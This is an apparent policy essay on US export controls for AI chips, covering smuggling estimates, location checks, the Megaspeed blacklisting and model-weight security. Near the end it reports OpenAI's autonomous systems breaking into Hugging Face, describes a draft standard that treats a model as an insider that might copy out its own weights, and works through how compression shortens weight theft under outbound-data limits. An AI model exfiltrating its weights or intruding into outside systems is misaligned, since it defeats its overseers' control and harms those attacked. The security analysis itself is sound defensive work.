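CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a calculation many times with different plausible values for the unknowns and records how often each result appears. It simulated smuggling through two kinds of front company: shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and working cloud companies that buy directly from server builders or chipmakers. CNAS took values for the number of fronts and the size of orders from known cases where it could, and estimated the rest.

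CNAS also compared other kinds of evidence. Six news outlets had separately reported large-scale smuggling, and one Chinese start-up founder guessed that China held more than 100,000 H100s. The online listings implied a similar stock. Sellers who gave a figure claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for complete servers and 400 for loose cards. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two resellers may advertise the same chips, or a seller may have none.

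The later prosecutions allow a rough check on the low end of CNAS's range. In one order that CNAS learned of through the press, servers with 2,400 H100s were priced at $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, the $510 million in servers allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025 would have held about 10,000 chips, as many as CNAS's lowest estimate for all of 2024. The comparison is loose because the years differ and newer chips cost more, but a true 2024 figure near 10,000 now looks unlikely.

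There may be many other networks of this size. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight with transactions above $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. But adding up such cases doesn't reveal how much smuggling goes unnoticed, so a wide range is a reasonable estimate of the total until investigators have better data.

### Checking where a chip is

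A location check could provide such data without a source inside the smuggling network. A trusted server sends the chip a random question, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres from the server for each millisecond of round-trip time.

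If a server in Singapore contacts a chip and receives a reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least about 26 milliseconds, and a faster one rules it out. A slow reply doesn't establish where the chip is, because a busy network, an indirect cable or a deliberate pause could delay the reply of a nearby chip.

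Owners should have to prove that their chips are outside China. CNAS recommends that chip designers add software for this, and suggests that BIS make periodic proof a condition of export licences. A chip shows that it is near a trusted server by replying quickly, so the method needs servers near the permitted sites. They must be much closer in places such as northern Vietnam, where a radius of 1,000 kilometres would include a good part of southern China. The method also fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key and uses another machine to answer in its place. A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot reply, but the missing reply gives an inspector a reason to visit.

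The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would also require chipmakers to share credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected that tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

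Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives were more confident in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

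By December 2026 the leaders of the relevant committees had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The bill was not yet law when Eastland reported the deal in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. That same week Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for government audits. The announcement makes it hard to keep arguing that tracking can't be done, though nobody has yet shown how well it resists a determined smuggler.

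The bill might still produce weak checks. In the committee's version, signal-based verification is one of several options, which also include "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and a buyer who knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating goods first. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the alleged display of dummy servers supports the point.

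### When the chip never moves

A Chinese company can avoid all these checks by renting chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia and downloading the finished model. Inspections and location checks would show every server in its place.

BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity, because the supplier ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice, which cloud companies cited widely. In October 2023, BIS prohibited unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not state whether renting out access to the chips counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips in the following years, and attributes much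 of the growth to data centres that served Chinese customers.

In May 2025, BIS issued a limited warning that training models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Ordinary commercial renting of computing power continued.

In a single rule, the United States restricted both exports to Southeast Asia and the renting of computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The part on renting requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China, or with a Chinese parent, more than a set amount of computing power. It also covers companies from Macau and other countries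 under an American arms embargo.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. Linked data centres count together towards the limit. A Chinese company that rented 500 chips from each of several unconnected operators would apparently stay below it, but would find it much harder to train one large model on them.

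The second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report listing the product, quantity, destination and parties to the sale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips sent to the United Arab Emirates now need licences too, with an exception for preapproved companies. For these markets, the reports give BIS part of the sales record that CNAS wanted for every controlled chip.

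Exporters must also keep evidence of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. A Singaporean start-up can hide a Chinese parent when it fills in the forms, but intelligence services may learn from bank reports and informants who pays its bills. Another difficulty is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. The same chips can train a language model, so a company's filing for the exemption is weak evidence of how it later uses them.

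The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS claims that renting above the limit has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls that claim contestable, and the National Law Review mocks it as retroactive. WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked the power to act without one. Another bill attached to the defence act, the AI Overwatch Act, has provisions on renting that might settle the question. Data centres that already serve such customers had 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

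### Resources and proposals

BIS has to police all this with a small budget. In June 2025 CNAS put its total funding at $191 million a year, including about $55 million for enforcement. That funding had shrunk in real terms while the bureau's duties grew. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported deals. The White House had asked for $313 million for fiscal year 2026, and CNAS urged Congress to grant it, arguing that fines would probably cover the extra cost. BIS also had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2024.

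CNAS also wants chip firms and distributors to examine their customers more carefully, and sellers to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner. It proposes rewards for whistleblowers and a right for private citizens to sue violators and keep part of the penalty. The Senate has passed a bill that would give informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected, Mangalorean reported as the measure went to the House. An informant, such as a warehouse worker, could be more useful than an intercept because he can usually testify in court.

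CNAS and Chung both want the intelligence agencies to give smuggling a higher priority. The agencies divide their effort according to the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a classified list of what the administration most wants to know. CNAS recommends placing export control enforcement near the top of that list and setting up a joint team of intelligence and Commerce Department analysts. Chung expects the agencies to keep treating enforcement as a secondary task, much as Casey admitted they did in 1981, unless they are ordered to make it a priority.

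Chung's plan is small enough to try quickly. About ten specialists from teams that already study computing power and smuggling would work inside BIS every day, in secure rooms borrowed from the Director of National Intelligence. This would require only agreements between the agencies, and no new law or money. Ten people would be a real addition to BIS, but their current teams would lose them, and the Director's office has just had large staff cuts.

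Companies might dislike the arrangement because they give BIS details of their customers and products, and may fear that spy agencies will read this information. Chung would deny the intelligence staff access to those files and have inspectors general check that this rule is followed. He also wants policymakers to clarify the difference between legitimate intelligence on foreign technology and spying for the benefit of American companies, which has long been banned, because he thinks the uncertainty makes the services too cautious.

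Better intelligence won't help much if the Commerce Department prefers not to act on it. The department is supposed to promote American exports as well as restrict them, and Chung blames that double role for stalling tougher measures. For example, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote access rule and directed its release. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule came out days after the Megaspeed affair had put chip diversion on front pages.

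### Is it worth chasing smugglers if China can buy or build?

In December 2025, prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper on the same day that President Trump announced Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s. The government gains less from catching H200 smugglers if Chinese companies can buy the chips legally.

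Chung had answered this objection earlier, when Washington allowed sales of the weaker H20 chip. He argued that the more exceptions the rules contain, the more officials need to know who receives the licensed chips and how they use them. He concedes that closer monitoring cannot fully offset the risk of letting more chips through. Licences also exclude the best hardware, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation beyond the H200. The AI Overwatch Act would keep Blackwell chips off limits for at least 18 months. In any case, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by late 2026, according to Eastland.

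China's own chips pose a longer-term challenge to enforcement. Beijing insists that the restrictions have only strengthened its industry. Of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025 whose hardware was known, CNAS found that only two were trained on Chinese chips. That count is old for this field, but Feith's low estimate of Huawei's 2026 output also suggests that China still depends on foreign chips.

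Even perfect enforcement would have had a limited effect in 2024. CNAS's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the AI training capacity China acquired that year (range 1 to 40 per cent). Most of the rest came from chips that Nvidia sold legally or that factories in China and Taiwan made for Huawei. CNAS expected the smuggled share to grow after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. Licensed sales and Huawei's output would reduce that share again, so the value of catching smugglers depends partly on decisions that intelligence services don't control.

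## The Megaspeed case: from warning to trade blacklist

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that buys servers containing Nvidia chips, installs them in Southeast Asian data centres and rents out the computing power. Its customers include Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. American export officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but the Commerce Department did not put it on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, weeks after newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies suspected one of its former executives of spying for China. The case is the fullest public example of what can happen between an intelligence warning and an export decision. However, most of the claims about the intelligence come from unnamed officials, and no court has tested them.

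### From boxed servers to the Entity List

Megaspeed began in 2015 as a Chinese video game developer called 7Road International, according to *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* (2026), a summary of CNN's reporting. Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen living in Hong Kong, became a director in 2023. *La mayor agencia de espionaje china reclutó a una mujer* (2026), Infobae's translation of a New York Times article, reports that she had ties to companies and investors around Shanghai and Zhejiang province that had moved from mobile games into data centres. Between June 2024 and February 2026, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology. The Times took that figure from trade records, according to *Reports Show Chinese Spy Agency Recruited Woman Close to Nvidia's CEO* (2026), a summary by the conservative site RedState.

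In late 2024 a US official found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Investigators suspected that the site was a transit point for restricted chips, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Was Briefed on Alleged Chinese Intelligence Operation Involving Nvidia CEO* (2026), which also draws on the Times. Unopened servers are a fair reason for suspicion because a company that rents out computing power earns nothing from them, but they might also have been waiting for an electricity connection. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation.

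The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) recounts the next steps, which the Commerce and Justice departments described in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore with local police, carried out an end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

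Singapore had opened its own inquiry in February 2025. Its Ministry of Home Affairs says it learned of the American interest only at the check on 24 June, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). Police questioned Alice Huang that day and took her passport. Megaspeed says she left the company in August.

American intelligence agencies were meanwhile monitoring her communications and found that she was in contact with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to her. Intelligence reports normally conceal the names of Americans like him, but officials can ask for them in a process called unmasking. Officials briefed President Trump in about autumn 2025, and he took no action.

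A classified memo reached other senior officials in spring 2026. It cited intelligence that China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian spy service, had recruited Alice Huang, according to *China’s top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, a Times report by Barnes, Mickle and colleagues. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had overseen the drafting, and officials were reading the memo before Trump's trip to China in May. The first list of executives invited on that trip left out Jensen Huang, though Trump later asked him to come. NDTV's *A Chinese Spy, Nvidia's CEO And A Secret Memo* says it is unclear whether the omission was related to the intelligence.

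The Times published its first report on 29 October 2026. A week later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room to act against Megaspeed, and Lutnick made no immediate commitment, according to CNN's sources. On 8 November, Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, and he resigned on 12 November. Commerce announced the listing of Megaspeed and six linked companies on 23 November. That same day, Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang, Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reported.

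### Were chips diverted?

Nobody has shown publicly that Megaspeed sent chips to China. BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" of the seven companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). That wording covers future conduct and doesn't assert that any diversion took place. The Justice Department had announced no charges against the company when it issued the joint statement. The affiliate's $4.8 billion in purchases doesn't establish where the servers ended up.

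Singapore police are investigating companies that bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. They want to know whether the servers then went somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared. In February 2026, police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences connected with those declarations. They returned her passport on 26 February, and she left Singapore the same day. They also gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning, because they believed she had given inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed.

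This finding does not clear the company. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue, and none of the six has been in Singapore since they began. The evidence was thin partly because foreign governments had supplied little of it. On 7 July 2025 Singapore asked the American authorities to help it obtain cooperation from the server maker Super Micro, and from September it repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI, according to Berita Harian's *MHA*. It received only limited help. With a server maker's records, investigators could compare the serial numbers it shipped with those of the machines now running in Malaysia. Washington may have held back to protect its own investigation into the diversion of Super Micro servers, which led to charges in March 2026, but that is a guess.

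Nvidia said it had investigated the diversion allegations in 2025 and "debunked" them. Jensen Huang was more cautious under oath on 3 December 2026. He told the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, and acknowledged that recent press reports had raised additional questions (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also conceded that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, though he was speaking of smuggling in general: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls.

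The accusation that Megaspeed helped China get chips can refer to smuggling or to renting computing power to Alibaba from data centres outside China. The public evidence of smuggling is circumstantial. The evidence of rentals is much stronger, but they may have been legal. BIS and outside lawyers disagree about whether BIS's rules covered such rentals before November 2026. Treating the two accusations as one makes the evidence of smuggling look stronger than it is.

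### Was Alice Huang working for the MSS?

People briefed on the intelligence told the Times that the MSS had recruited Alice Huang to gather information about Jensen Huang. They said Beijing wanted to learn more about American AI chips and perhaps to influence Nvidia to push for the sale of its best chips to China. The intercepts behind this assessment are secret. The Times did not identify any information Alice Huang allegedly passed to Beijing.

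CNN reported on 13 November that American officials disagreed about the evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026) notes that Reuters could not independently verify the espionage claims. The dispute may partly be about what counts as recruitment. A data-centre executive with investors close to local government in Shanghai would have ordinary reasons to talk to Chinese officials, so contact alone would prove little. Evidence that an intelligence officer had given her assignments would be much stronger.

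A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the Times reporting "unsubstantiated" and "nothing but smears against China", according to The Business Times' *China recruited exec at Singapore data centre firm to spy*. Alice Huang did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment. Singapore's finding isn't evidence for either side, because its police were not investigating her for espionage.

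Jensen Huang testified that he gave her nothing sensitive or confidential and did not believe she was a spy. But RMF24's *Nie tylko Huang. Prokuratura wzywa przedstawicieli Nvidii do złożenia zeznań* reported that, according to a summary by Republican committee leaders, he acknowledged in a closed session with House members on 1 December that she had been able to use his phone freely in China at least once. If the summary is accurate, that was a serious security lapse whoever she worked for, and a spy with such access might not have needed his cooperation.

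The alleged attempt to influence Nvidia is harder to assess. Jensen Huang has argued for years that selling chips to China would create competition for Huawei and slow its progress, and Nvidia stood to earn a great deal from those sales. His lobbying is therefore weak evidence that anyone manipulated him. Nvidia's spokesman said customers do not ask the company to press Washington to change chip policy.

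Intelligence officials sometimes give Americans a defensive briefing to warn them that a foreign service may be targeting them. ABP Live's *Trump Knew Of Suspected Chinese Asset's Ties To Nvidia CEO, Report Says* cites people familiar with the surveillance who said Nvidia's CEO never received one, and he confirmed this in his statement to the Senate. Officials may have feared that a warning would reach Alice Huang and end a useful source of intelligence. They at first believed he was unaware of her alleged work, but some later doubted it, which would have made a warning look riskier. Without a warning, someone they considered a possible spy kept her access to the head of the most important AI chip company.

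### Did officials act on what they knew?

Export officials had moved fairly quickly, requesting Nvidia's records and inspecting Megaspeed in person within about eight months of opening the case. The listing came 17 months after the inspection. According to CNN, Lutnick was among the senior officials who had heard about the suspicions months before the press did.

In the meantime, Nvidia's own "no sell" list was the main known barrier to Megaspeed getting new chips. Chris McGuire, a China technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, says Megaspeed kept buying after June 2025. In RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), he also asks whether Nvidia's ban covered two subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The trade records run to February 2026,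 which gives his claim some support. But the published total doesn't separate purchases made before and after the ban, and the affiliate could have bought servers from other suppliers without Nvidia's knowledge.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on the list. Huang found out only "sometime later" and could not recall when, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In November 2025, more than four months after the ban, he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. A company may reasonably stop selling to a customer on suspicion alone, but Huang's public assurance gave outsiders no hint that Nvidia's own lawyers had been worried enough to do so.

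Commerce says in its defence that it discovered the problem itself. In the joint statement, the two departments said "proactive monitoring" had revealed suspicious activity, and they praised Commerce's work as excellent. They added that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump, and that export penalties had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden years. Commerce also says its agents followed procedure.

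The investigation did begin early, in 2024, but that was before Lutnick took office. The 17 defendants show that the government was pursuing chip smugglers, but RedState notes that the departments identified none of them as a Megaspeed defendant. The departments' statement did not mention the Entity List, although Bessent and the senators were complaining that it had not been used.

### Why the listing took so long

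Megaspeed knew of the American interest once BIS agents had interviewed its chief executive, so a common reason for avoiding public action, that it would alert the suspect, cannot explain much here. Commerce also went ahead with the listing while the criminal investigation was still open. Prosecutors may have had narrower worries about witnesses or documents, and by November 2026 press coverage had left them with less to protect. At some point after August 2025, Justice asked the Commerce agents to pause their work, according to the Times.

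Weak evidence explains the lack of criminal charges better than it explains the delay in listing Megaspeed, because listing a company takes far less proof than convicting it. Officials cited only a risk when they listed Megaspeed, and they announced no new evidence in the 25 days between the first Times report and the listing. Unless they found something in those weeks and kept it secret, they probably had enough to list the company well before the story broke.

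Trade policy plausibly explains the later part of the delay. Commerce had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. The administration had also held off listing more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Reuters reporting in The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*. The Times reported that Trump had been wary of disrupting Nvidia's sales or trade with China when he heard about Alice Huang. His government also had money at stake, because he had announced in December 2025 that it would take 25 per cent of the revenue from approved H200 sales to China. But this policy doesn't explain why Commerce left Megaspeed off the list between June and October 2025, when it was still adding other companies.

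Critics have pointed to Nvidia's influence to fill that gap. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays the Times's account that Commerce investigators declined a meeting with Nvidia in August 2025. According to that account, Teter then contacted them and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had led him to believe the company could talk to them. The pause came later, but that doesn't prove Teter caused it. Justice, which asked for the pause, was taking over the case and could have wanted the agents to stop for that reason.

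The Justice Department's later actions also complicate the claim that Nvidia stopped the investigation. Prosecutors have subpoenaed the company for information about Megaspeed and the diversion of Super Micro's products, and some requests were several months old by December, according to Bloomberg reporting in Yeni Şafak's *US subpoenas Nvidia in alleged China chip smuggling investigations*. Bloomberg's sources say the department regards Nvidia as a potential witness, not a target. Democratic lawmakers have opened their own inquiry into how much influence the company had over Commerce's investigation.

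Bessent blamed Commerce, saying that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that "Commerce has the pen". The formal rules give Commerce less power than that suggests. The End-User Review Committee, which decides who goes on the list, consists of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Commerce chairs it, but the members can add a company by majority vote, according to the Federal Register. If Bessent's four agencies were the other four members, they could have outvoted Commerce.

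He may have been counting agencies that have no vote, or the four may never have forced a vote. A chair can also slow a decision by not bringing it forward, and BIS has to write and publish the final rule. Commerce's control of the process is a plausible reason for the delay, but the other departments need to explain why they did not use their votes. Their leaders began complaining publicly only after the story broke.

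Trade policy and Commerce's reluctance together seem the most likely explanation from late 2025 onwards, but the summer of 2025 is still hard to explain. Lutnick may have to explain it on 17 December 2026, because the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena if he doesn't appear voluntarily. RMF24 reported that he had agreed to testify behind closed doors.

### Does the listing change anything?

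McGuire claimed that the listing "has ZERO effect", in a post quoted by HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). He objected that it lacked a label called Footnote 4. An Entity List entry normally restricts only goods that are subject to American export rules. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so those rules cover them only if there is a further legal link. A "foreign direct product rule" provides one by covering foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Footnote 4 applies a broad rule of this kind to a particular listed company. Commerce did not use it for Megaspeed, although McGuire says it had previously done so for Chinese companies that it listed over their access to advanced AI chips.

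Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that he overstates the problem. A separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and BIS kept that worldwide reach when it changed the regulations on 19 November. All seven listed companies are in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, which the new licence requirement for advanced chips already covers. The listing made those licences much harder to obtain, because officials now review the seven companies' applications under a "presumption of denial".

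On this reading, which seems better, the listing blocks new advanced chips. Without Footnote 4, Megaspeed may still be able to buy some less powerful foreign-made AI chips, networking chips and other data-centre equipment. McGuire suggested that Commerce might have left the footnote out by mistake, or deliberately to limit the restrictions. Neither Commerce nor Nvidia could easily reverse the listing, because the committee must agree unanimously to remove a company.

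A listing in the summer of 2025 would probably have done more. Buyers in Malaysia did not then need a licence for advanced chips based on location alone, so an Entity List entry would have created a new legal obstacle for the affiliate while it was still buying. By late November 2026, the new country rule already provided much of that protection.

The listing doesn't shut down the servers Megaspeed already has, and governments in the region are better placed to deal with those. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 24 November that it would advise every data-centre operator in the country not to provide space, infrastructure or services to the seven companies. If operators follow that advice, it could disrupt Megaspeed's existing business more than any American licence decision. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it expects companies to take them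 into account and will not tolerate fraud to evade them, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore bars Alice Huang, linked to Nvidia CEO, since February*. UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore’s Megaspeed* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American action an abuse of export controls and promised measures to protect China's interests.

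## How intelligence services can help AI companies guard model weights

In the chip cases, inspectors could visit a warehouse to check whether the servers were there. When someone steals model weights, nothing goes missing, because the lab still has its own copy. The lab runs the network and does most of the guarding, but intelligence services know more than any company about the foreign hackers most likely to attack it. They can help the lab prevent the theft or notice it in time.

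### RAND's five levels

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 specialists from government, AI companies and the security industry. RAND focused on weights because they hold the results of all the expensive work on chips, data and training methods. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only chips to run them on and the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas, because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage and most employees can do their jobs without being able to copy them.

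RAND sorts attackers into five classes according to the skill and resources behind an operation, and defines a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Ordinary commercial protection, such as two-step logins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; logs of every sensitive use; outside security reviews |
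| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

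The same government can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND estimates that leading states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful at top priority. Stealing a frontier model might well justify one of those top-priority operations.

RAND also lists 38 routes by which someone might reach the weights, in nine groups. Some are familiar to any security team, such as software flaws and stolen passwords. Others involve suppliers, break-ins, eavesdropping, or employees who have been bribed or threatened. Eight of the routes are probably too difficult for criminal gangs but feasible for states, so a company that has only dealt with criminals may have no defence against them. Securing one route doesn't protect the others, so a lab with excellent software can still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

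In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. It saw no way to use the products then on sale to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and some of the equipment it recommended still had to be developed. RAND concluded that the full set of measures would "likely require assistance from the national security community". A company can't, for example, run agents inside a foreign spy service or designate a site as secret under the law.

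The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation that had top priority. RAND's levels therefore rest on expert judgement rather than on counts of the attacks each set of measures has stopped.

### Work towards SL5

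A non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force published the first draft of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former NSA cybersecurity director contributed to the draft, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

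The draft places the weights in sealed "enclaves" inside a network that has no outside connection. A physical device limits how much data can leave an enclave, so the weights should stay inside even if every other protection fails. Larger amounts of data have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres.

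A model that sits on an isolated network can't easily serve customers. The task force is thinking mainly of a lab whose AI has begun to do most of the lab's research. The model would then be worth more inside the company than on sale, so the lab would lose less by isolating it. The draft also treats the model as a possible insider that might try to copy its own weights out. That worry became less abstract in July 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

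The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a lab could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with its own money, but that SL5 would take at least five years, until 2031 or later, and need active government support. 2031 seems safer to plan around, because current AI chips lack some of the security features that the draft calls for, and chipmakers need years to add them.

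Gekker and colleagues set their priorities with more than 20 experts from industry, government and research. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs and could profit from some of the recommendations. They disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it influenced the work.

No lab can yet convincingly claim to meet SL5, because the standard itself is still an incomplete draft. Claims about lower levels are hard to compare because companies set their own requirements, in documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. RAND warned that organisations that define strong security for themselves can reach very different answers. Outsiders can't easily translate a company's own level into RAND's, or check that the company has reached it. Gekker and colleagues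 want common audit methods partly for this reason.

### How long copying takes

Model weights are so large that limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them gives a defender time. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. If the company lets at most 10 gigabytes a day leave those machines, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 200 days to copy the weights over the network.

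He would need less time if he could compress the files first. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report compressing a model sixteenfold with little loss of ability. At that ratio, 2,000 gigabytes would shrink to 125, which would take 12.5 days to copy. Their model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters, so that ratio is only a guide to what might be possible with frontier models. They found signs that larger models may shrink even further. But for the largest model, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which doesn't establish how well the model would work.

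Each extra day gives the company another chance to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of detection per day, so the chance that a theft lasting *T* days goes unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 per cent, a thief who needs 200 days has a 13 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed, while one who needs 12.5 days has an 88 per cent chance. To reduce the faster thief's chance to 13 per cent, the company would have to raise *p* to about 15 per cent or cut the outbound limit to 625 megabytes a day.

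In practice, the odds would vary from day to day. A thief has to get into the network before he can copy anything, which gives the company more time, and ordinary traffic uses up some of the daily allowance. But an alert is useful only if someone acts on it before the copying ends. If an agency took three weeks to clear a secret warning for release, the warning would arrive well before the end of the 200-day theft but after the 12.5-day one had finished.

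Tight limits can also harm customers, because a model's answers leave the data centre over the same connections. RAND's specialists argued heatedly about whether limits are extremely useful and nearly harmless, or ineffective and very disruptive. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical person uses ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, ten gigabytes would serve about 330,000 people for a day, far fewer than use a popular chatbot.

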